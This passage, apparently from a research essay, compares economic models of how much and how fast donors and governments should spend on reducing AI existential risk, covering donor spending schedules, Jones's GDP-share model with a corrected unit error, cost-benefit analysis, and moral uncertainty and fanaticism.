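Cook replied that people who fund work on AI risk share a goal, so treating them as a single actor works well enough. He conceded that the implementation was "subtly problematic" in a way that Trammell had identified, and he had not computed results with a corrected approach. The problem with units doesn't affect the main table, but Trammell found other errors too. The range of 5 to 35% a year is therefore more useful as evidence that spending should depend heavily on timelines than as a source of rates to copy.

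Another reader suspected the model contained an error because donors who followed it would have to lower their standards so much. The model assumes donors can always find another project only slightly worse than the last. But they might already have run out of good projects, and wasteful grants could damage the field's reputation.

### Dickens's 2026 model

In his 2026 post, Dickens considers how fast to empty his donor-advised fund, an account for money already committed to charity. He assumes that the money will be worthless after the singularity, so he wants to give it all away before then, in equal yearly amounts. Early gifts have longer to compound, for example by helping an organisation grow, while later gifts benefit from better information. He keeps the amounts equal because he doesn't know which advantage is greater.

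If the singularity were certain to come in five years, he would give 20% of the fund a year, and if it were certain to come in ten, 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, he gives half the fund at each rate, which means 15% a year for five years and then, if the world hasn't changed, 5% a year for five more. In general, the gift in year T, as a share of the starting fund, is

sum over all t from T onwards of (probability that the singularity comes in year t) / t

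With a median of seven years, this rule leads to a first gift of about 20%. If he knew the date was exactly seven years away, he would give only 14% a year. Uncertainty raises the first gift because an early date would call for a much larger gift, while a late date would reduce it only a little. Suppose the date follows a log-normal distribution, with about two thirds of the probability between 3 and 16 years. A donor following the rule would then give away about 19% of the starting fund in the first year, 7% in the fifth and 2% in the tenth. Dickens advises recalculating before each gift, since another year without a singularity changes the forecast.

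Unlike the other two models, this one has no objective to maximise and doesn't measure the benefit of safety work. Following it can also waste some of the fund. In the example with two possible dates, a quarter of the fund is still unspent if the singularity comes after five years, and by assumption that quarter does no good.

The model ignores investment returns, which a commenter called OscarD considered a serious omission. Based on their recent record, he expected funds that invest in AI to return about 50 to 100% a year. He also argued that if AI and its supply chains grow from about 3% of the world's capital today to most of it, their owners could see their investment grow thirtyfold in a decade. That is about 40% a year, below his expected range, so the argument supports returns of 50% or more only if investors can outperform the AI industry as a whole. He thinks they probably can by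 making more targeted bets.

Dickens usually assumes that investments will return 5% a year after inflation, which is too little to change his results much. He argued that a few excellent years for AI stocks are not evidence of more to come. Other investors have seen the same record, so prices should already reflect it, and stocks that do unusually well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. He did not rule out that AI stocks are a good investment, but he wanted a reason to think the market has priced them too low.

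Their disagreement matters for the schedule. A median of seven years corresponds to a chance of roughly 9% each year, if the chance is constant. A dollar saved for a year at a 5% return is then worth 95 cents on average, because it might become worthless before the donor can give it away. At a 50% return it is worth 1.36 dollars. The break-even return is a little over 10%, so a donor who accepts Dickens's 5% should give soon and one who accepts OscarD's 50% should wait. This assumes that a dollar given next year will do as much good as a dollar given today. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, doubted that because he expects other people to give more as they become richer and more aware of AI, which is a reason to give before they do.

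### Why the three answers differ

| | Dickens, 2021 | Cook and Corlouer | Dickens, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | All AI safety donors | All AI risk donors | One donor |
| Aim | Highest expected logarithm of leftovers | Highest chance of success | Equal gifts until the singularity |
| Value of leftovers | Logarithmic | None | None |
| Growth of savings | Constant rate | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | Ignored |
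| What money buys | Research, immediately and at any scale | Research and influence, with diminishing returns within each year | Not specified |
| Spending when AGI is near | 5% a year (median ten years away) | 25–35% a year (median eight years away) | About 20% at first (median seven years away) |
| Spending when AGI is far off | 3% a year at peak (median 29 years away) | 5–15% a year (median 28 years away) | No figure |

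Differences between the models other than how they value leftovers may explain some of the drop in this table from spending about 30% a year to 5%. The early draft of the 2021 model and Cook and Corlouer's model both gave leftovers no value, yet their spending schedules differed. Under some conditions, the draft's schedule was to spend the whole budget at once, while the highest average in Cook and Corlouer's main results is 35% a year.

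A likely reason is that spending quickly makes money much less productive in Cook and Corlouer's model but not in Dickens's draft. With the exponent of 0.3, spending $800 million evenly over eight years produces more than four times as much research as spending it all in one year, before allowing for the 3% that becomes outdated each year. On the other hand, influence fades so quickly that the funder has to keep paying for it even when AGI is far away. This raises spending in the columns for 2040 and 2050, and the 2021 model has no similar effect.

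The right spending rate also depends on how fast unspent money grows. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it grows by an average of about 14% a year from 2022 to 2030, so a funder that spends 12% a year ends the period with slightly more than it started with. If the money grew by 5% a year instead, the same spending rate would shrink the fund.

Dickens showed how sensitive his model is to such inputs when a reader asked about people's time instead of money. He assumed that the community had only 1% of the workers it would need and that recruiting and training more would earn a 20% return. With the median date still at 2050 and leftovers still valued logarithmically, the model's best plan was to do no research until 2050 and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into it.

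The percentages in the first two models are shares of the money that remains, while those in the 2026 model are shares of the starting fund, so they aren't directly comparable. In the 2026 model's example with two possible dates, the gift in the sixth year is 5% of the starting fund but 20% of what is left by then.

The best way to isolate the effect of the objective would be to run the same program twice, changing only the value of leftovers. Cook and Corlouer published their program as an editable notebook, so someone could correct the errors, add A + u(M) to the integral and compare the two schedules.

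### Timelines in 2026

The first two models are several years old, so a donor should read their dates as numbers of years away. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer noted that the median forecast for AGI on the website Metaculus was 2040, 18 years away. Metaculus (July 2026), in its list of questions on AGI, gives October 2032 for the first general AI system, six years away. Dickens's seven years is similar. For a donor who accepts either forecast, the closest column in Cook and Corlouer's table is now 2030, with spending of 25 to 35% a year. The closest result from the 2021 model is 5% a year, for a median ten years away.

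Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. That is 24 years away, which falls between the columns for 2040 and 2050. If the difficulty is medium, using this forecast instead of the earlier one lowers the best rate from about 30% a year to between 10 and 12%.

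The models weight each possible date only by its probability. A donor may also want to weight it by how much good her money would do if AGI came then, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls leverage. The usual argument is that early dates offer more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. One commenter on the forum post *Broad Timelines* adds that early dates are easier to plan for because the world will have changed less by then.

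Forethought points out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of its researchers estimated how likely a near-best future is if fully automated AI research arrives by 2027, 2035 or 2045 and no takeover follows. One gave 21%, 27% and 14%, and the other gave 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. A very small group is more likely to end up with power if AI arrives early, and they expect authoritarian governments to have more control over the future if it arrives late. On the first researcher's estimates, a donor should favour work aimed at 2027 over work aimed at 2035 only if it would reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more. On the second's, the threshold is 54%.

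They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet that condition, but funders probably don't, because new organisations could not use tens of billions of dollars well so quickly. They therefore suggest that funders working to prevent a takeover focus on dates around 2035, and that people working to improve the future in other ways focus on dates closer to 2045. They call the note rough and say that if they had made the estimates on another day, the earliest date might have looked best.

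In the formula, this means letting A vary with the date. If an early and a middle date are equally likely, but a good outcome is worth 29 to 54% more at the middle date, the early date's effective weight falls from 50% to about 40%. In the two-decade example with A at 100, that lowers first-decade spending only from 62% to 59% of the fund. The harder problem for a funder is finding enough good projects before an early deadline.

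### Money in 2026

The $4 billion in Cook and Corlouer's model came from an estimate that donors linked to effective altruism held about $32 billion and would spend roughly 15% of it on AI risk. More than half of the $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks of the post.

Donors may soon have far more than this. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the AI company Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the wealth created by leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what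 people intend to give.

Only some of this money will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how much. If the co-founders spent 15% of their pledge on it, they alone would provide about $17 billion, four times the figure in the model. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring, and the shares may have lost value by then. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away.

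A larger fund doesn't always justify a higher rate of spending. In Cook and Corlouer's model it does, because more money brings the steep part of the S-shaped curve within reach. With ten times the starting money, the funder spends at a much higher rate, and U rises from 0.317 to 0.668. The foundation in the earlier one-decision example faces diminishing returns from the first dollar. If it had a billion dollars instead of 100 million, its best safety budget under logarithmic utility with A at zero would rise from 14.7 million to about 83 million, but that budget would fall from 14.7% to 8.3% of the fund. A donor who receives a windfall therefore has to judge whether the field has already reached the scale at which money starts to make a real difference.

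The dispute between MacAskill and Carol N about large donors can be put on the same scale. From August 2026, when she wrote, to the end of 2029 is about three and a half years. If the donor gives evenly over that period, MacAskill's 5% of the budget is about 1.5% a year, lower than the peak rates in the 2021 model for dates before 2050. Carol N's 30 to 50% is between 9 and 15% a year, close to what Cook and Corlouer recommend for medium difficulty and a distant AGI. The comparison is loose because these budgets cover all of a donor's giving, not only AI safety.

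MacAskill thinks donors could spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year well today. Carol N thinks they could spend much more, and mentions that 20 billion dollars will be spent on the 2026 American elections alone. She also argues that giving now creates better opportunities later, because new organisations need time to earn trust and find out what works, and donors need practice at making large grants.

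The two sides also disagree about when the deadline falls. In the 2021 model, safety spending stops at AGI, and in the 2026 model, all useful giving stops at the singularity. Forethought's podcast rejects AGI as a hard deadline because donors could pay for AI labour during the intelligence explosion. Cook and Corlouer allow for a short period of this kind with their fire alarm, but they assume that donors could use only about a tenth of their money in it and that last-minute research would depend very little on the amount spent. If MacAskill is right that donors could productively spend most of a large fund in such a period, all three schedules have them spending too early.

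## Setting a society's spending

A foundation has to guess what its money will achieve after TAI, whereas a society that spends on safety gives up some of its living standards. People already trade living standards against small risks of death when they choose jobs or buy smoke alarms, so economists can use those choices to estimate how much a society should spend on safety without first deciding what a good long-run future is worth.

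In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what the United States should spend by weighing the resources it would have left against the chance of a good future. He had asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* whether a society should accept AI at all. Here he assumes AI will arrive regardless and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by staying at home. Jones uses this to show that people will pay a lot to avoid a risk of that size, without claiming that 4% was the right amount.

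The value of a statistical life supports the same conclusion. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the $85,000 the average American produces in a year. Spread over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, that is roughly 5 to 10% of income a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, so the budget also depends on how much risk the money can remove.

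### The two-period choice

In Jones's model, a society has income y during a period of T years, ten in his baseline. It spends x on safety and consumes the rest. The period ends with a one-time risk of extinction, δ(x), and survivors then enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V. The society maximises

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

where β discounts the future. This differs from the foundation's objective in one important way. People consume y − x before the danger arrives, so they enjoy it whether or not they survive. The foundation gave up leftovers that it could have used only after a good outcome, so it spent more on safety when its odds were poor. Jones's society makes a certain sacrifice, and only the number of percentage points of risk it removes matters.

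At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much utility today as it adds in expected future life:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, we can rearrange this as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the discounted value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a year's consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. Jones uses values he considers low for the other two, 0.01 for η and 1% for δ. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%.

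This is only a rough guide, because η and δ change as spending rises. For a full solution, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that each year's GDP spent removes half of the removable risk that remains. Spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%. He sets γ at 2. He also reduces v to about 120, because a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left when the danger arrives and those years are discounted.

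| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth 5 million dollars | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

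In the baseline, spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If safety work is more effective, the budget falls to 12.5%, because less money achieves most of the risk reduction. In the last row, Jones adds a future population the same size as today's and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This population is far smaller than those in Bostrom's argument, but including it nearly doubles the budget.

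Since most of these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values. The risk varied between 0 and 2%, for example, and the removable share between 0 and 100%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7% and lowered the share of runs with a best budget of zero to 13%.

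The best budget is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones's approximate condition for this is

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of getting rid of all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, WTP is half of 1% times 120, or 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, which is 3. If safety work were five times less effective, it would be 0.6 and the society should spend nothing.

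### Ten years of spending

The baseline budget is hard to reconcile with that willingness to pay. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. Removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP, and the spending removes only two thirds of that risk.

The cause appears to be mixed units. In the March 2025 draft, Jones counts ten years' GDP as an income of 1 and uses that unit to work out how much safety the money buys, but he measures the value of life, v, in single years of consumption. In ten-year units, a v of 120 becomes 12. The draft's opening estimate avoids this problem because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years. Jones used the same formulas in slides from August 2025.

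With consistent units, T drops out of the condition for zero spending. The left side becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best budget in the baseline is zero. We can confirm this without the formula. Spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, and 0.25% of 120 is 0.3, so the society would pay a year's GDP for a benefit worth 0.3 years' GDP.

| Extinction risk without spending | Best spending as Jones calculates it | Best spending with all ten years' cost counted |
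|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Spending now begins only when the risk is above about 2.4%. The figure for the case that counts a future generation falls from 29.5% to about 5%. In the simulations, spending would be zero in more than 80% of the runs and would average roughly half a percent of GDP. The rough guide of 1.8% becomes 0.18% a year for ten years.

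Half a percent of American GDP is still about 150 billion dollars a year. But the correction removes the support for Jones's stronger claim, repeated in the abstract of the published chapter, that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. The corrected budgets also depend much more on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The budgets are still very large at those levels, but at his own baseline of 1% they are zero unless the society cares about future generations or safety work is more effective than he assumes.

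### Curvature and the boom

Using a higher curvature than logarithmic utility has little effect on this model's best budget. In Jones's original baseline, that budget is 18.0% of GDP when the curvature γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), 15.8% when it is 2, and 14.2% when it is 3. The value of a statistical life fixes how much survival is worth compared with a dollar today, so curvature only determines how quickly the utility lost with each further dollar rises as spending grows.

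It matters more if survivors will be much richer. Suppose a year of life is worth six years' consumption today and the discount rate is 2%, as in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% raises the value of the future by 57% with logarithmic utility, 5% when γ is 2, and 2% when γ is 3. The next table shows the effect on safety spending. It counts all ten years' cost and assumes a 10% risk, which happens to give the same budgets as Jones's original baseline.

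| γ | Best spending with the value of life fixed | Best spending when 10% growth makes survival more valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 14.4% |

Jones's cutoffs showed that a society with logarithmic utility is more willing to gamble on AI. It is also more willing to pay for safety, because if AI is coming anyway, the same large potential gains are worth protecting.

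A boom had the opposite effect for the foundation, because the foundation was giving up money it would otherwise have kept until it was rich. The society gives up consumption now, before anyone is richer. A government could borrow and let richer people repay the debt later, but the researchers and computers still have to come from today's economy. The country as a whole can postpone the sacrifice only by investing less or borrowing from abroad.

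### Why richer societies buy more safety

A society that is already rich is in a different position from one that only expects to become rich. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) studies how a planner's spending on safety changes as technology advances. New technology can be dangerous, but it also makes people richer, and the planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. According to the paper's 2024 abstract, growth leads to larger sacrifices because each dollar of consumption matters less and the future being protected becomes more valuable.

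Jones's model, with the full cost counted, can illustrate both. At a 2% risk, the best budget today is zero. If everyone's consumption doubles and γ is 2, a year of life becomes worth 13 years' consumption instead of six, and the best budget rises to about 7% of GDP. Under the logarithm, a year of life rises only to 6.7 years' consumption, and the best budget stays at zero. (Both figures assume that a year's GDP still removes the same share of the risk.)

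Risk can therefore rise while a society is poor and inventive, then fall once it can afford to protect itself. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth can lower total risk by shortening the dangerous period, if some risky technology already exists and stagnation isn't safe. In that case, the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero.

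Their argument assumes a planner who can trade consumption for safety. A commenter on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which discusses an early version, objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. A society that expects TAI within ten years also can't rely on the argument, since it may not get rich first.

Gan reaches a different conclusion about timing when the danger is brief. In his model of an AI company's computing power, safety work's share should be largest relative to customers' share near the start of an 18-month "takeoff period", because knowledge gained early reduces all the risk that follows. His result differs from that of growth models because he assumes that a given loss of customer services matters equally at every date, that the danger ends with the takeoff, and that safety knowledge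 depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety rather than the amount.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments don't need a new theory of value to spend more on these risks. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion people, at about 1.85% over the decade.

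Shulman and Thornley think the programme would lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, this would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At 7 million dollars a life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. They assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year leaves 646 billion dollars, well above the cost. About 517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

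Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, not 0.1. With that figure, a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

At most 10 billion dollars of the programme goes to AI safety and governance. On the most cautious assumptions, this spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0016 percentage points, or one in 65,000.

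Shulman and Thornley also prefer this method for a political reason. If a government treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, it could justify extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might build sealed underground colonies, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for safety. Voters would not accept this. They think a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much and could survive an election. Governments could still pay for a few things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges, to the extent that voters want them.

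A little altruism supports more spending without going that far. An extension of Jones's model, summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, lets people divide their income between consumption, AI safety and saving strangers' lives through foreign aid. Existing aid budgets show how much a country will give up to save a stranger. Safety work protects about eight billion strangers at once, so a country that values them consistently should spend more on it. This raises the rough guide from 1.8% of GDP to 4%. If the spending lasts ten years, both figures fall to a tenth, so the proportional increase stays the same.

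The figure of 10 million dollars per life in these calculations measures what Americans will pay for their own safety, which is the relevant figure when a government asks them to consume less. One reply to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) points out that some charities in poor countries save a life for about 5,000 dollars (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). Some readers think this undermines the calculations, but the lower figure is relevant to a different decision, a donor's choice between charities.

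### How much safety money can buy

Shulman and Thornley conclude that reducing the risk is a bargain, while Jones's corrected baseline implies that no spending is worthwhile. They value lives similarly, so most of the difference comes from their estimates of what it costs to reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's American GDP, about 29 trillion dollars, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which works out to 116 trillion dollars per point. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate is 4 trillion dollars per point, and their best guess is 0.8 trillion. Some of the gap is justified, because their programme also covers pandemics and nuclear war, where there are well-understood things to buy, such as protective equipment and better vaccines.

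Neither price comes from evidence about AI safety work. Jones chose his to represent a middling case, and Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. The form of Jones's risk function also makes small budgets look like poor value. In his baseline, the first dollar removes only about 1.4 times as much risk as the average dollar would if the first year's entire GDP were spent. If a few cheap projects could achieve much of the possible risk reduction, a small budget could be well worth spending even when a large one is not.

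A government can avoid choosing a function by calculating a break-even point. Suppose the United States spends 100 billion dollars a year for ten years, or about 3,000 dollars per person in total. If the remaining life of the average American is worth 7.5 million dollars, the spending breaks even by lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.96%. Jones's function implies that the spending would achieve less than half that reduction. Someone who finds a reduction of 0.04 points plausible should support the spending regardless of γ.

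Gan measures what society gives up for safety in AI services instead of GDP. In his main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, about two months' worth, and the company uses the freed computing power for safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. He presents these figures as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, not as estimated probabilities. But if safety research mainly needs computing power that already exists, the cost to the public could be much lower than a tenth of GDP.

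More spending could also increase the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it, and worries that a sudden $100 billion a year would do net harm. Jones's model rules this out by assuming that more spending always lowers the risk. The economist Danial Lashkari points out in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to separate safety spending from a slowdown. If safety rules also delay useful AI, their cost includes the lost growth.

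Lashkari also asks whether society should be averse to ambiguity, which means preparing for the worst probability in a plausible range. Ambiguity aversion favors spending more if only the size of the risk is unclear. But if the effect of the spending is also unclear, the worst case may be a high risk that money can't reduce, and the best response to that is to spend nothing.

### Whether the price of a life applies to extinction

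Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from small, separate risks, often around one in 10,000, that leave the rest of society unharmed. Jones applies that value to a single event that kills everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the threat but questions applying the value this way. Doing so assumes that the cost of extinction is the sum of the costs of the individual deaths, and people may not behave as if they believe that.

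As a test, she looks at asteroids, which could also cause extinction. She generously estimates that the United States spent 3 billion dollars on planetary defence, including a successful deflection test in 2022, and estimates that this halved the risk. Over ten years, that lowers an American's chance of dying in a collision by about 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, the cost comes to about 750,000 dollars per life saved, a tenth of the 7.5 million dollars that Jones uses.

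Chevalier's estimate treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill the whole American population. Leaving those asteroids out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still far below $7.5 million. She suggests that the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge, so low spending doesn't necessarily mean that people place a low value on survival. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority. Her figures are therefore better evidence of what governments will spend than of what they should spend.

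She also points to free-riding. A country that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, but a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, so other countries can benefit without paying. If one country slows its AI development for safety, others may even speed up theirs. Jones treats society as a single person, so his model leaves out the need for governments to agree on who pays.

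The value of a statistical life may also miss catastrophes that leave people alive. Lashkari mentions an extreme concentration of power as one possibility, and this measure gives no guide to how much harm it would do. He also notes doubts about the survey behind the 5% estimate, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's complaint that many questions took existential risk as their starting point. Spending is zero in the corrected model until the risk reaches about 2.4%, so those doubts matter more for the budget than the choice of γ.

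### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Impatient_Longtermist puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over 100 million dollars. The post's claim that this is too low by a factor of more than a thousand is based on Jones's original figures. But the corrected average for the United States, about 150 billion dollars a year, is also more than a thousand times the 2024 spending.

Spending has grown since then. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders, the advisory group Longview directed more than 60 million dollars in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and its running total rose by 177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give 100 million dollars that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund 20 to 40 million. The digest also reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about a billion dollars across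 all causes in 2025. Even if philanthropists spent a billion dollars on AI safety alone in 2026, it would be about 0.003% of American GDP. These figures exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

In a January 2026 article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He put it at 1% of GDP or more, which is over 310 billion dollars a year. In his August slides, he had suggested that about a third of that, 100 billion dollars, was straightforward to justify.

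Other public priorities receive sums on this scale. Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP and investment in AI at about 1%. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A third of all American AI investment would be about $100 billion a year, the amount in Jones's slides.

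Philanthropy is unlikely to reach that level. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from Ransohoff's estimate that giving from new AI wealth will be 37 to 100 billion dollars a year across all causes. PierreChuzeville then asks how much of that would reach AI safety and how much the field could use well. If a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be 3.7 billion dollars a year, about 0.01% of American GDP. Spending near 100 billion would have to come mostly from governments or AI companies. Jones suggests a tax on the specialised chips that run AI as one way to pay for it.

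## Deciding when unsure which objective is right

A foundation may find both objectives partly convincing. Suppose the foundation with 100 million dollars has 99% credence that A is zero and 1% that A is a million. It would spend 14.7 million dollars on safety if it were sure that A is zero, and nearly everything if it were sure that A is a million.

It could average the two objectives, weighting each by its credence, and spend whatever gives the highest average. Or it could divide the money, putting 1% of the fund under a manager who believes A is a million and 99% under a manager who believes A is zero. Averaging leads to spending 98.8 million on safety, and dividing to about 15.5 million.

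### Averaging the objectives

Both objectives contain the same p(x) and the same logarithm, so their average is the original formula with A replaced by its expected value:

p(x) × [0.01 × 1,000,000 + ln(W − x)]

The expected value of A is 10,000, even though the foundation is 99% sure that A is zero.

| Credence that A is a million | Expected A | Best x when averaging (millions) | Total x when dividing (millions) |
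|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| One in a million | 1 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| One in 10,000 | 100 | 67.7 | 14.7 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 98.8 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 99.9 | 23.2 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 99.98 | 57.3 |

When averaging across objectives, a credence of 1% leads to nearly the same decision as 50%, but one in 10,000 leads to a very different decision from zero. Few people can tell whether their own credence is zero or one in 10,000. With a larger A, even smaller credences matter. If A might be 10^20, a credence of one in 10^18 is enough to justify spending 67.7 million.

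Averaging is still the natural rule when the doubt is about facts. A depends partly on whether people will be able to settle space and whether a friendly AGI would end all later dangers. A town that thinks a flood has a 1% chance of happening multiplies the damage by 1%, and the foundation has no obvious reason to treat a 1% chance of a vast future differently.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) extends this reasoning to doubts about morality, as long as the moral theories can be compared. In one example, a diner thinks ordering factory-farmed chicken is probably slightly better than not ordering it, but isn't sure whether animals have rights. She should order something else, because she would lose little by doing so if animals have no rights, but ordering the chicken would be a serious wrong if they do.

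### Tiny probabilities of vast value

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that even the tiniest chance of a good outcome is better than a modest good for certain, provided the outcome is good enough. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives the example of a donor with 2,000 dollars. She can prevent one death from malaria for certain, or pay for research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. If she maximises expected value, she should fund the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

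Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong to him too, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to something worse. A donor might think a risky option is no better than a safe one, however large the prize. She judges options by the total value of all history, including the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, and she doesn't know how good life was there. Her choice can't affect that, so both options' totals include the same unknown amount.

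If that amount is uncertain enough, adding it changes the comparison. The risky option then has at least as high a chance as the safe one of reaching any given total, and a higher chance of reaching some totals, so she has to prefer it. But if she spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how good life was there, she would return to her original view, no matter how good it turned out to be. So she must choose the risky option today even though she knows that full information would change her mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

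The argument works only if uncertainty about the past is very wide. Discussing a similar example set in ancient Egypt, Wilkinson concedes that a donor may know enough history to narrow that uncertainty and avoid the problem. But he thinks it absurd for her beliefs about history to affect her choice at all.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) find serious problems on both sides. For example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him ten years instead, with a 99.9% chance that the ticket works, then a hundred years for another 0.1% reduction in that chance, and so on. Each trade looks worth taking. But after 50,000 trades, his ticket for 10^50,000 years has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

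Anyone who wants to avoid this result must refuse one of the trades or deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Beckstead and Thomas call it timid to refuse a trade that slightly lowers the probability of the prize, however much larger the prize becomes, and reckless to accept every trade in the series. Someone who maximises expected value is timid if value has a ceiling and reckless otherwise.

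Under timid theories, what we should do now can depend on remote events that nobody can change. Under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite good is better than any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible but still spend almost all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia.

Deciding that value probably has a ceiling doesn't keep a foundation from being reckless. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if it averages over moral theories and gives any credence to a reckless one, it must itself be reckless. The foundation's 1% credence in an A of a million has this effect on a smaller scale. Beckstead and Thomas present the result as a problem for averaging over moral theories, but it could equally be a reason to accept that recklessness is unavoidable.

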